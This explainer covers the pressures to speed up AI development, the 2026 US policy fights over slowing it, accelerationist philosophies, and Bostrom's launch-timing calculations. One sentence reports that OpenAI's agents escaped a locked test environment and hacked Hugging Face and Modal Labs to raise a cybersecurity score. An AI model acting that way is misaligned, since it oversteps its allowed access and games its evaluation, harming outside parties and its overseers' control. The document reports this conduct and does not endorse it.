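# Pressure to accelerate AI development and what it means for governance

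## Why the wish for faster AI is treated as a governance problem

Companies want advanced artificial intelligence soon because they expect to profit from it, governments because they fear that a rival will have it first, and some people because they hope it will cure diseases that would otherwise kill them. Calls to go slower used to come mostly from academics, sceptics and campaigners outside the industry. In 2026, co-founders and chief scientists of AI companies began making such calls, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Speed has since become a political question of whether governments should leave the pace to developers and their investors or put checks on it.

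In September 2026 both answers came from some of the same people. On 29 September President Donald Trump and executives of six AI companies agreed at the White House on a one-page accord of voluntary safety controls. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". "Press ahead" is Basu's interpretation, since the companies' promises concern auditors and internal controls. But Trump also repeated his support that day for building data centres fast, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). One signatory was Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He called the accord "a start", though earlier that month he had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that "we must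 slow the pace" at which AI models gain capabilities.

Amodei's view had changed within the year. In January, he had called any substantial slowing untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. He made that argument in "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay that Kahn (2026) discussed in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*.

### The basic concepts

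An *acceleration motive* is a person's, company's or state's reason for wanting advanced AI sooner. Amodei gives the personal reason that his father died of a disease only a few years before a cure arrived.

Such motives combine with competition to create *acceleration pressure*, which pushes even reluctant actors to move faster. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they said every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Fortune (2026) listed Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. As the blogger thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

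Much of the pressure to accelerate AI development comes from a *race*, in which developers or states gain from being first and can move faster by doing less safety work. Suppose two frontier developers (companies that train the most capable models of their time) are a few weeks apart. If the one behind skips a month of testing, it releases first and takes the customers, so its rival has a reason to do the same.

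An *external cost* is harm or risk that falls on people other than those who make a decision and profit from it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, which is only a partial example because research involves more than code. Amodei believes that this process has started across the industry and could outpace people's ability to control the results. Recursive self-improvement also raises the stakes of a race, because a developer with a small lead might use its better models to widen it.

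*Pacing* means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities improve, without stopping development. A company would be pacing if it waited to train a stronger model until outside evaluators had confirmed the safeguards on its current one.

*Preemption* occurs when a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte. The draft would have overridden state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

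### The case for scrutiny

The case for scrutiny is the argument that the wish for faster AI needs political and technical checks, although wanting something sooner is usually a private matter. The argument does not depend on anyone being greedy or careless. It consists of five claims, and legislators, critics and some of the developers' own staff argue for different ones.

1. The motive is strong and widely held. Profit, national advantage, belief in progress and the fear of death all favour speed, so a person whom one of them leaves cold may well feel another. Money spreads the motive further. By Axios' estimate roughly 40% of the American stock market now rests on the AI story, which gives a stake in the technology's progress to savers who have never thought about it.

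2. Acting on the motive puts risk on people who did not choose it. A customer can turn a product down, but nobody asks the hospital whose network a runaway agent breaks into. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lawmakers behind three state laws warned that, if researchers cannot reliably keep models from going rogue, essential systems on which society runs are at risk.

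3. Competition binds even those who would prefer to go slower. The usual picture is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which every player would rather that all slow down than that all race, yet each does better by racing whatever the others do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer", a remark that Axios quoted in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If the dilemma describes his company's position, it cannot act on that belief alone without losing ground.

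4. The same motive weakens the regulation meant to contain it. In May 2026 Trump postponed signing an order on AI oversight because he feared that such a policy could dull America's technological edge, Newsday (2026) reported. The order that he signed in June made participation voluntary. It encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access to a model before release, where earlier drafts had 90, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Officials give the same reason for opposing other rules: in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), they object to regulations that hinder American leadership and to the cost of complying with varying state laws.

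5. Persuasion and goodwill cannot remove the motive, so legal and technical limits are needed. Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, takes Amodei as his example. Amodei is very worried, Karpf (2026) observed in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, yet not worried enough to delay his company's flotation on the stock market. Amodei has promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can punish a bank.

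Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the jobs site Indeed, sits on the board of a political committee that backs AI guardrails. In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, Hyams (2026) makes most of the case for treating the wish for faster AI as a governance problem. He calls the drive for speed the root of AI's many dangers and points out that its loudest advocates have a financial stake in it.

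If the wish for speed is strong enough to weaken an executive order, it may also be strong enough to weaken the legal limits that advocates of this case recommend as the cure. Their case depends on the pressure being able to overcome goodwill but not law. They need to support that claim separately, because it is narrower than the claim that the pressure is strong.

### The opposing case

Delaying AI can also harm people. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023, in a passage that Hyams quotes and attacks, that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement begun in 2022 that favours the fastest possible technological progress, opposes any regulation of AI. Fortune (2025) described accelerationists in Washington and Silicon Valley as people who expect caution and regulation to do more harm than good. The argument against delay doesn't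 depend on extreme views. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even roughly right, delaying the cures by a year would mean a year of deaths that medicine could have prevented. The people who died would not have chosen the delay, just as the victims of a runaway agent would not have chosen the risk.

The strength of the case for faster AI depends on how much sooner it would bring cures and how much safety would improve with more time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved very little because the models of that time were too weak to show the failures that researchers now need to study. He thinks an extra year or two today could greatly reduce the danger. Someone who takes the danger seriously may still oppose a slowdown if they doubt that developers would use the time well.

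Opponents also argue that competition produces safety and quality. A model that breaks into other companies' systems is a bad product, and customers can go elsewhere. "Safety is how trust is earned," said Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, at the White House. Anthropic itself has long spoken of a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. Days before the July letter, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others had defended open models, which anyone can download and inspect, as the path to safety, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI czar until March 2026, argues that product liability also disciplines developers already and that no approval regime should replace it, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. In Europe, strict liability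 covers standalone software from 9 December 2026, which means an injured person need not prove negligence.

This reply is strong when the person harmed is the buyer, who can stop buying. Liability extends it to other people, who can sue. But courts act after the harm, and a company can pay damages only up to what it owns, so the larger the possible disaster, the less the threat of a lawsuit deters the company.

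Critics also question who would gain from a slowdown. Amodei wants a waiver of antitrust law so that developers can coordinate, and OpenAI's chief executive has backed his call for a slowdown, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Sacks replied that the two companies could slow down whenever they liked and needed no exemption "so you can form a cartel". From the anti-monopoly side, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Plaintiffs in an antitrust suit accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of having already coordinated a slowdown, at a possible cost to paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company asking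 everyone to slow down is the one now winning.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) answers the suspicion of bad faith by pointing out that in 2013, before he worked in technology and before Anthropic or OpenAI existed, Amodei was discussing the danger that superintelligence might destroy humanity. Researchers with no company to protect share the worry. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or higher. This is a good answer to the charge that the warnings are a sales trick, but a weaker one to the charge that a slowdown would favour the leading companies, since a sincere person can propose a rule that happens to protect his own market share. Karpf shares the suspicion and concludes that the government should set the limits, so distrust of the companies is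 not by itself an argument for faster development.

### What could settle the dispute

Essays, manifestos and surveys offer some evidence of how strong and how common the motive is. They show which reasons people will give in public, but they are weaker evidence of what drives decisions. An executive has good reason to talk about cures before revenue, and executives' statements about danger call for the same caution. A life-expectancy calculation can estimate how much risk a person who cared only about living longer would rationally accept for faster medical progress. The result holds only for the odds and values assumed, and it does not measure what anyone actually wants.

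Incident reports document harm to outsiders and how it reached them. But nobody can work out how likely a catastrophe is from a break-in at two companies. Estimates of that likelihood rest on expert judgement alone, and a survey of experts shows only what they believe.

Three kinds of evidence bear on whether competition pushes AI developers to move faster than they want to. With a formal model, researchers can prove what follows from certain payoffs, but not whether AI companies face those payoffs. In an experiment, they can set the payoffs and watch real people choose, though the participants usually have little at stake and no shareholders to answer to. Studying what AI developers actually do provides evidence about the right actors and stakes, but developers change course for several reasons at once, and researchers can't observe what they would have done without competitors.

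For regulation, the evidence consists of drafts, orders, votes and payments. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to federal records cited by The Straits Times. The records establish the payment and its date, but its effect has to be inferred. The cut from 90 days to 30 is also ambiguous, because it could reflect pressure from developers or an honest judgement that a month is enough. The best evidence would be a rule that officials had settled on and then dropped, with a record of who asked them to drop it.

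Failed voluntary slowdowns make it more likely that goodwill cannot work, but they do not prove it, and a single voluntary slowdown that lasted while rivals pressed ahead would refute it. Even if goodwill failed completely, that would not prove that law can do better. Law's prospects depend on whether the United States and China could hold each other to a limit, whether inspectors can detect a forbidden training run, and how far governments have restrained other profitable technologies. A precedent shows that restraint was possible once, for a technology with its own costs and visible traces, so its relevance depends on how closely AI resembles that technology.

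## Who wants faster AI, and the reasons they give

Many people who want faster AI have never explained why. A few writers have given their reasons at length, and they disagree more than their shared label, accelerationism, suggests. Some want machines to serve people better and sooner, while others would accept machines replacing people.

### Nick Land's runaway process

The British philosopher Nick Land, in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), traces accelerationism to *Anti-Oedipus*, a 1972 book by the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. They suggested that the revolutionary path might be to push the market further instead of withdrawing from it. Land's own version starts from feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback when it turns the heating down in a room that is too warm, which returns the temperature to where it was. In positive feedback,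 a change causes more of the same change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound rises to a howl.

1. Commerce and industry form a positive feedback loop. Profit pays for better machines, and better machines bring more profit.
2. The loop has no purpose beyond its own growth. Humanity is "its temporary host, not its master".
3. Decisions take time, and the faster the loop runs, the less time institutions have to make them.
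4. So nobody can steer the process or stop it, and "the only way forward is through".

In another essay, *Teleoplexy* (Urbanomic), Land strengthens the first premise by treating technology and economics as almost the same thing. A society that consumes less today to build better tools is investing and inventing at once.

The fourth step is weak because a loop can feed itself and still be limited by a shortage of electricity, a court order or a treaty. For example, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer, which has been recovering for decades. Land's answer to such cases is partly a matter of definition. He counts anything that reliably speeds society up as capital and any restraint as only a delay, so no event could show him to be wrong.

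His better reply is that governments had decades to act on air pollution and the ozone layer, so those successes are poor guides if AI develops so fast that a law is out of date before it passes. This is a serious point, but it does not favour acceleration, because someone who believes that institutions are running out of time could just as well try to give them more, as Amodei does.

Land also gives his readers no reason to help the process along. He calls it nihilistic and doesn't promise that anyone will like where it leads. Later accelerationists gave their readers a reason to help.

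### Effective accelerationism and the "will of the universe"

Guillaume Verdon, a former Google engineer, announced effective accelerationism on Twitter in May 2022 under the name "Beff Jezos". He has admitted that the announcement was partly a joke, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. In July he and a co-author made a more earnest case for the movement in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which starts with physics and moves on to politics.

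1. Matter tends to rearrange itself so as to capture more usable energy and turn it into entropy, which is roughly energy too dispersed to do any work. Verdon and his co-author take this principle, "dissipative adaptation", from the physicist Jeremy England.
2. Life, intelligence and capitalism all grew out of that tendency. Markets move resources towards organisations that are useful to civilisation, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
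3. Competition among many variants finds improvements that planners miss, because planners have too little information and their models are too simple.
4. Most of the universe's energy lies beyond Earth, and intelligence will have to leave biology behind to reach it.
5. People should therefore speed the process up, and governments should leave new technologies to the market.

For the third premise, they cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. In its simplest form, it says that the average growth rate of a population rises at a rate equal to the variance in its members' growth rates. Suppose two companies split a market equally, and one grows by 10% a year and the other by 4%. The average is 7%, and each company is three percentage points away from it, so the variance is 0.03 squared, or 0.0009. In the first year the average rises by a little under a tenth of a percentage point, because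 the faster company gains market share. If both companies grew at the same rate, the average would not rise.

Variety does have that advantage, but fitness in Fisher's theorem means only growth. If one company grows faster because it skips safety tests, the same arithmetic describes an industry in which safety testing dies out. To show that competition leads to good outcomes, Verdon would need a separate reason to think that the fastest-growing companies also do the most good.

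The move from physics to ethics is weaker still. Verdon and his co-author want to follow the "will of the universe", but the fact that nature tends toward something is not a reason to help it along. A reader replied beneath their text with the example of a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines, because it is the will of the universe that her nitrogen and phosphorus return to the soil. Moreover, if the universe will produce greater intelligence whatever people do, their help is unnecessary, and if it won't, the tendency is too weak to settle the matter and people have to decide on other grounds.

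Verdon and his co-author also have another argument. They regard life and intelligence as a very special state of matter, and they think only a civilisation that keeps finding new energy can preserve it. This argument rests on a value and a factual claim, and the objection about nature does not apply to it. However, it supports growth over centuries and gives little reason to release this year's models a few months sooner. A civilisation that wrecked itself by hurrying would also fail to preserve the life and intelligence that Verdon values.

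He also uses "survival" in an unusual sense. Most people would want the survivors to include their grandchildren, but he and his co-author say that e/acc has "no particular allegiance" to biological life. They dismiss the worry that machines without consciousness might inherit the future, arguing that conscious ones would outcompete them, but they offer no evidence that consciousness is a competitive advantage.

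The founders of e/acc deny that it is indifferent to whether AI works safely, though opponents sometimes read it that way. Bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder, has called reliability engineering "valuable work", The New Atlantis reported, and he and Verdon have said repeatedly that they support efforts to align AI with human welfare. They object to slowing development out of fear. Their only general answer to who decides that a model isn't ready is the market.

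### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. 404 Media noted that he had put "e/acc" in his Twitter name and that the manifesto links to two of the movement's anonymous leaders. He shares their admiration for markets but not their detachment from humanity. *Trump 2.0 Runs on Tech Accelerationism* (Metcalf, 2025) quotes him as saying that "the techno-capital machine works for us", whereas Land thought people were merely the machine's hosts. Andreessen also wants more people, and believes the population could reach 50 billion and then grow far beyond that on other planets (Jones, 2023).

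Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, examined the manifesto alongside one text by researchers who fear extinction and one by critics of AI's present harms. With a single text for each camp, they can show how Andreessen argues but not what accelerationists in general believe. The passages that they and 404 Media quote yield this argument:

1. Everything good comes from growth, and only technology can keep growth going without limit.
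2. More technology can solve any material problem, including the problems that technology caused.
3. Markets discover what works, and they do it better than any central authority.
4. AI will prevent deaths.
5. So slowing AI costs lives, and to prevent a life-saving AI from existing is "a form of murder".

In the last line, Andreessen counts the people who would die waiting for AI but not those whom a badly made AI might kill. By his own standard, releasing a dangerous system early would also be a form of murder.

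The third premise also has limits. Markets correct a mistake when somebody notices it, the company responsible loses money, and enough survives for others to try again. These conditions hold for a bad phone app, but not for a harm that nobody can undo. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) find e/acc's faith in markets more worrying than its faith in technology, and argue that accelerationists would run twenty-first-century technology with an eighteenth-century economic system.

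O'Neill and colleagues, economists and environmental researchers who want rich countries to stop pursuing growth, argue that competition and profit reward speed at the expense of safety. That is enough to damage the third premise. They go too far when they write that building advanced AI in an economy devoted to endless growth would train the AI to pursue growth as well. A company can chase profit by selling a model that does what its customers ask, without the model adopting the company's aim.

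In Andreessen's defence, regulators also make mistakes, which nobody corrects quickly. An official who approves a harmful drug can expect a scandal, but one who delays a good drug by two years rarely hears about it, because it is hard to identify the people the drug would have saved. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and does not share the manifesto's blanket enthusiasm, agrees that American drug regulators are far too cautious, citing slow approval of Covid tests and of vaccines for Covid and malaria. This is a strong argument for most technologies, but it is much weaker for AI, because its worst failure might leave nobody alive to learn from it.

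### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Buterin replied to both Andreessen and e/acc in November 2023 with a proposal he called d/acc. The "d" stands mainly for defensive, but it can also stand for decentralised, democratic or differential. Like the accelerationists, he begins with the benefits of progress. Life expectancy rose so much over the past century that even the world wars look like brief dips on the chart, and he thinks delaying such progress by a decade would do terrible harm.

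Unlike them, he would speed up defensive technology first. Some inventions make it easier to attack people and others make it easier to protect them, and the profit motive alone won't lead people to develop the right ones. Solar panels became cheap, he argues, because decades of concern about the climate led engineers, companies and governments to work on them. People also have less need for a powerful authority to keep them safe when defence is easy. In biology, defensive technology means cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines that people could give themselves by nose spray within a month of a new pandemic. In computing, it means hardened operating systems, and cryptography that lets people prove they are citizens without revealing who they are.

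Buterin starts from what he values, chiefly that people should keep control over their own lives, and asks which technologies would help, rather than trying to derive a duty from a trend. This approach is hard to apply because many inventions have both defensive and offensive uses. An AI model that finds flaws in software helps both the engineers who repair them and the thieves who exploit them. Buterin admits that the line between the two is blurry, but replies that ideas such as freedom are also blurry and still useful. His reply is fair for vaccines and air filters, but less helpful for general-purpose AI, where the same advance in training improves both kinds of use.

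Buterin's examples also have a flaw. People lived with London's smog, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer for years before solving them, but he thinks a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, might leave no survivors.

To address that danger, Buterin has proposed something stronger than defence. In January 2025 he suggested liability rules and, if those proved too weak, a "soft pause". Chips inside the most powerful computers would need new signatures every week from several international bodies. The bodies could cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two by withholding these signatures, Bitcoinist reported. This answers the objection but makes d/acc less appealing. Buterin distrusts plans that give a small group great power and hope for the best. Under his proposal, no single body could keep the computers running alone, but a few bodies would still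 be able to shut off most of the world's computing power.

### Motives that need no philosophy

Most of the people who speed up AI would continue even if someone refuted all these essays. O'Neill and colleagues name competition, profit and speed as the incentives that drive AI development. People can act on these incentives without believing anything about the future of intelligence. For example, an investor can fund a data centre for profit without accepting a theory of entropy.

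Pride in the work is another reason. The New Atlantis describes a technology industry that had lost public affection after 2016 and whose venture funding had fallen sharply from its 2022 peak, so AI gave it a badly needed boost to morale. Many people who adopted the e/acc label did not work on AI but were tired of apologising for technology. Buterin observed that the safety movement's main message to AI developers was that they should stop, while e/acc told them they were already heroes. Engineers who have spent years building their skills will find the second message more appealing.

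Scientific curiosity is a similar motive. A researcher may want to find out what a larger model can do and give little thought to its uses. Economic growth appeals to people who will never train a model but hope for higher incomes or tax revenue. The size of these gains is very uncertain. The forecasts that O'Neill and colleagues collected range from an extra few percent of output over a decade to growth that keeps accelerating.

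The belief that a careful developer should be in front can also lead people who are frightened of AI to build it. They reason that somebody will build advanced AI anyway, and that whoever leads can study the strongest models and set an example for the rest, so the leader should be a company that worries about the risks. Anthropic's "race to the top" is a version of this argument. Its weakness is that every developer can believe it is the careful one. If three companies each believe this, their caution gives all three a reason to hurry.

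Unlike profit or curiosity, this last motive depends on the assumption that others will not stop. If a rule slowed everyone equally, the careful developer would lose its reason to rush, and so would officials who want speed mainly because they fear China's progress. Investors would still want returns, and researchers would still want to know. A company can therefore race and call for a general slowdown without contradicting itself, though outsiders can't easily tell such a company from one that simply likes being ahead.

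### Did e/acc fade or win?

By 2026 some people who had followed e/acc online were calling it dead. They said the label had almost vanished from Twitter (now X) and the large London meet-ups had stopped. One explanation they offered was that the movement gave its followers nothing to do except post. Another was that it had got what it wanted, a technology industry free to build, and had no further reason to exist. Others replied that plenty of people in technology hold e/acc's views without using its name.

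These ideas are still discussed publicly. In January 2026, a16z reposted the 2023 episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discussed the manifesto. In March, Verdon and Buterin debated for over an hour and a half on a podcast from the firm's cryptocurrency arm (a16z crypto, *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, 2026), and a16z reposted the conversation in April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). But a16z is Andreessen's own firm, so these episodes are poor evidence that the ideas have a following.

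Metcalf, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, thinks that the ideology moved into government. He argued in June 2025 that accelerationism holds together the alliance between the American far right and a group of technology investors. He cites Trump's executive orders to remove obstacles for the AI industry, and the use of AI to replace civil servants under Elon Musk's cost-cutting project, DOGE. However, he uses "accelerationism" to mean hastening the collapse of existing institutions, rather than wanting better models sooner. He also attributes to the whole group a belief that AI should rule over people, which is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's line about the machine that "works for us".

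Metcalf shows that e/acc's supporters and the administration wanted some of the same things, but it is harder to establish that the movement influenced policy. An official who opposes regulation because a rival country might get ahead, or because donors asked, would draft the same order as a follower of Verdon. Trump cited America's technological edge when he postponed his oversight order, and that concern is far older than e/acc. The movement's policy aims did well in Washington, but probably would have even if the movement had not existed.

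### How many people share the wish

A manifesto shows that its author wants faster AI development, but not how many others do. There is little data even on e/acc's followers. The New Atlantis reported that an informal Twitter poll found them split about evenly between left and right, which at least suggests that the early movement was not simply a branch of one party.

In November 2023, Buterin polled people on three social media platforms about whether they would rather see highly advanced AI delayed by ten years or monopolised by a single group with a ten-year lead. He ran three polls on each platform, one each for a company, a government and an international body as the monopolist. Delay won a majority in all nine polls, and won by at least two to one in seven. The samples were small and were not chosen to represent the public. Because the only alternative to delay was a monopoly, people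 who chose delay might still prefer several companies competing at full speed. The polls are therefore better evidence that people distrust concentrated power than that they dislike fast progress.

Researchers' views are better documented, but the best-known results concern risk. In a large 2023 survey of computer scientists that O'Neill and colleagues cite, about two thirds thought advanced AI was more likely to turn out well than badly. Yet 38% put the chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction at 10% or more. A person can expect a good outcome and still see a one-in-ten chance of disaster. The 2024 survey found a larger share who saw this much risk, but it had different respondents, so the difference doesn't show that alarm grew in a year.

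The 2023 respondents also gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. These forecasts don't measure whether respondents want faster AI, because a researcher may dread powerful AI that they expect soon or be impatient for AI that they expect late. Optimism doesn't measure this either, since someone who thinks that AI will probably go well might gladly wait five years to make that more likely.

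The evidence is therefore uneven for the first claim in the case for scrutiny, that the motive is strong and widely held. Investors, company founders and the officials who share their aims clearly want faster AI, and they have the money and position to act on it. Hope for what AI might bring is much more widespread, at least among computer scientists, but many of them are also seriously worried. Even without majority support, a few companies with enough capital can set the pace for everyone else.

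## A calculation of how much risk a longer life would justify

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate how much danger a person should accept in return for a longer life. Bostrom, who helped make the risk of human extinction from AI a serious subject, still thinks that superintelligence could kill everyone, but he points out that doing without it isn't safe either. About 170,000 people die every day, and ageing will kill most people now alive within decades unless medicine changes radically. He therefore compares AI development to a risky heart operation for a patient who will die without one, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

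Bostrom takes a *person-affecting* view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Amodei's hope for cures is a milder form of the same motive, but Bostrom states it precisely enough for others to check his calculations.

### Launch now or never

Suppose the only choice is between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Bostrom assumes people have 40 years left on average without it, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. He assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine will stop ageing and everyone will face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). If the launch fails, he assumes everyone dies immediately.

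Let x be the probability of failure. Launching gives an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years of life, and never launching gives 40. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The general rule also allows for changes in the quality of life. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate with it, and let q₀ and q₁ be the value of a year of life in each case. A constant death rate of m gives an average of 1/m years, so launching is better when

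x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, giving people 60 instead of 40, the limit would fall to 33%.

The 97% is essentially one minus the ratio of 40 to 1,400. It is the highest risk at which expected years of life still increase, and Bostrom does not claim that a risk of that size is acceptable. His later models matter more because nobody faces a choice between now and never.

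### How long to wait

A heart patient might postpone an operation until a better surgeon is available, at the risk of dying in the meantime. Bostrom models this choice by assuming that safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe by a fixed fraction, g, each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. If the risk starts at p₀, the wait that gives the most expected years of life is

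t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)], where r = −ln(1 − g)

If the formula gives zero or less, launching at once is best. These are some of Bostrom's results for people with 40 years left:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
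| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety research is fairly slow. If research is fast, the danger is soon small and there's no need to wait longer. If it is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls. In this calculation, launching at once is therefore best even with a 50% chance of killing everyone, if the risk falls by only 1% a year.

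This example uses Bostrom's formula but does not come from his paper. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year. One person has 40 years left on average and another has 10. The table gives each person's chance of living to see a successful launch.

| Wait | Risk at launch | Person with 40 years left | Person with 10 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 year | 16% | 82% | 76% |
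| 3 years | 10% | 83% | 66% |
| 5 years | 7% | 82% | 57% |
| 10 years | 2% | 76% | 36% |

The risk falls by four percentage points in the first year of waiting. That delay helps the person with 40 years left, who has only about a 2.5% chance of dying that year, but hurts the person with 10 years left, whose chance is nearly 10%. The first does best by waiting about three years, until the risk is near 10%, and the second by launching at once. The dividing line between waiting and launching at once is about 18 years of remaining life.

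A three-year wait adds nearly 50 years to the first person's life expectancy and takes more than 180 from the second's. In this example, then, the old and the ill have a much stronger motive for speed than the young have for delay.

Bostrom's formula, however, overstates how impatient the average person should be, because it assumes that people are equally likely to die in every year. An average of 40 more years then implies a 2.5% chance of dying each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of a world population of roughly eight billion. The actual rate is lower because most people alive are not yet old, and their risk of dying comes mainly later. Using 0.8% instead of 2.5% lengthens the best wait in the example from about three years to about eight and lowers the risk at launch to about 3%. A healthy 20-year-old would have less than a 1% risk of dying during a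 ten-year wait, while the danger from AI fell from 20% to about 2%.

The same figures give a rough test of the argument from daily deaths. With eight billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Even if superintelligence would end ordinary death on the day of its launch, a year's delay would prevent more expected deaths than it caused if it lowered the extinction risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Judging the argument therefore requires an estimate of how much a year's delay would lower that risk, as well as the number of people who die each day.

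### What a future year is worth

The calculation so far counts every year of life equally. Many people care less about distant years, and Bostrom also tries a discount of 3% a year. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching is better than never launching therefore drops from 97% to about 44%. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the discount changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

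A better life after the launch favors launching sooner. If it were twice as good, launching immediately would again be best in that case, even with the discount. But however good that life might be, a person who can quickly improve their chance of reaching it should still wait.

People may also value extra years less when they already expect many. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. Bostrom accounts for this with a standard economic formula in which the value of a life rises with its length raised to the power 0.74. The best wait in the same case becomes 4.4 years. If safety research were faster and the 50% risk fell by 10% a year, the best wait would be 8.4 years, and the risk at launch would still be about 21%.

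So a person whom the model treats as cautious accepts a one-in-five chance that everyone dies. Bostrom took the 0.74 from health economics, where researchers ask people about lives of ordinary length. Applying it to how people value their nine-hundredth year is a guess, and someone who saw little value in living past 100 would accept much less risk.

### Who has the most reason to hurry

Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should, other things being equal, want superintelligence sooner than people who are comfortable and healthy. They have less to lose and more to gain, and the old and sick can't wait for the risk to fall. Many ethicists give extra weight to helping the worse off, and a government that did so would have a further reason to hurry.

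A possible reply is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. This view favours longer delays, because the young stand to lose years that the old have already enjoyed. Bostrom answers that old age seems less worth prolonging mainly because of the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, though it doesn't show that their claim to more years should outweigh a child's.

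The conflict matters politically because there can be only one launch date. A dying person can try an experimental drug without making anyone else take it, but can't have superintelligence early without exposing everyone to the risk. Politicians and investors are often older than the people their decisions affect, so some of them have a personal reason to prefer an earlier date than would be best for most people. Bostrom also considers the opposite problem, where the people in charge are always healthy and in no hurry, and each new group of them may find its own reasons to postpone the launch.

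### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In his more detailed models, Bostrom separates the time it takes to build superintelligence from any pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to speed up once the system exists, because researchers can then test it directly and use it to help with their work. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after the system is built, 25% a year for the next 12 months, and more slowly after that.

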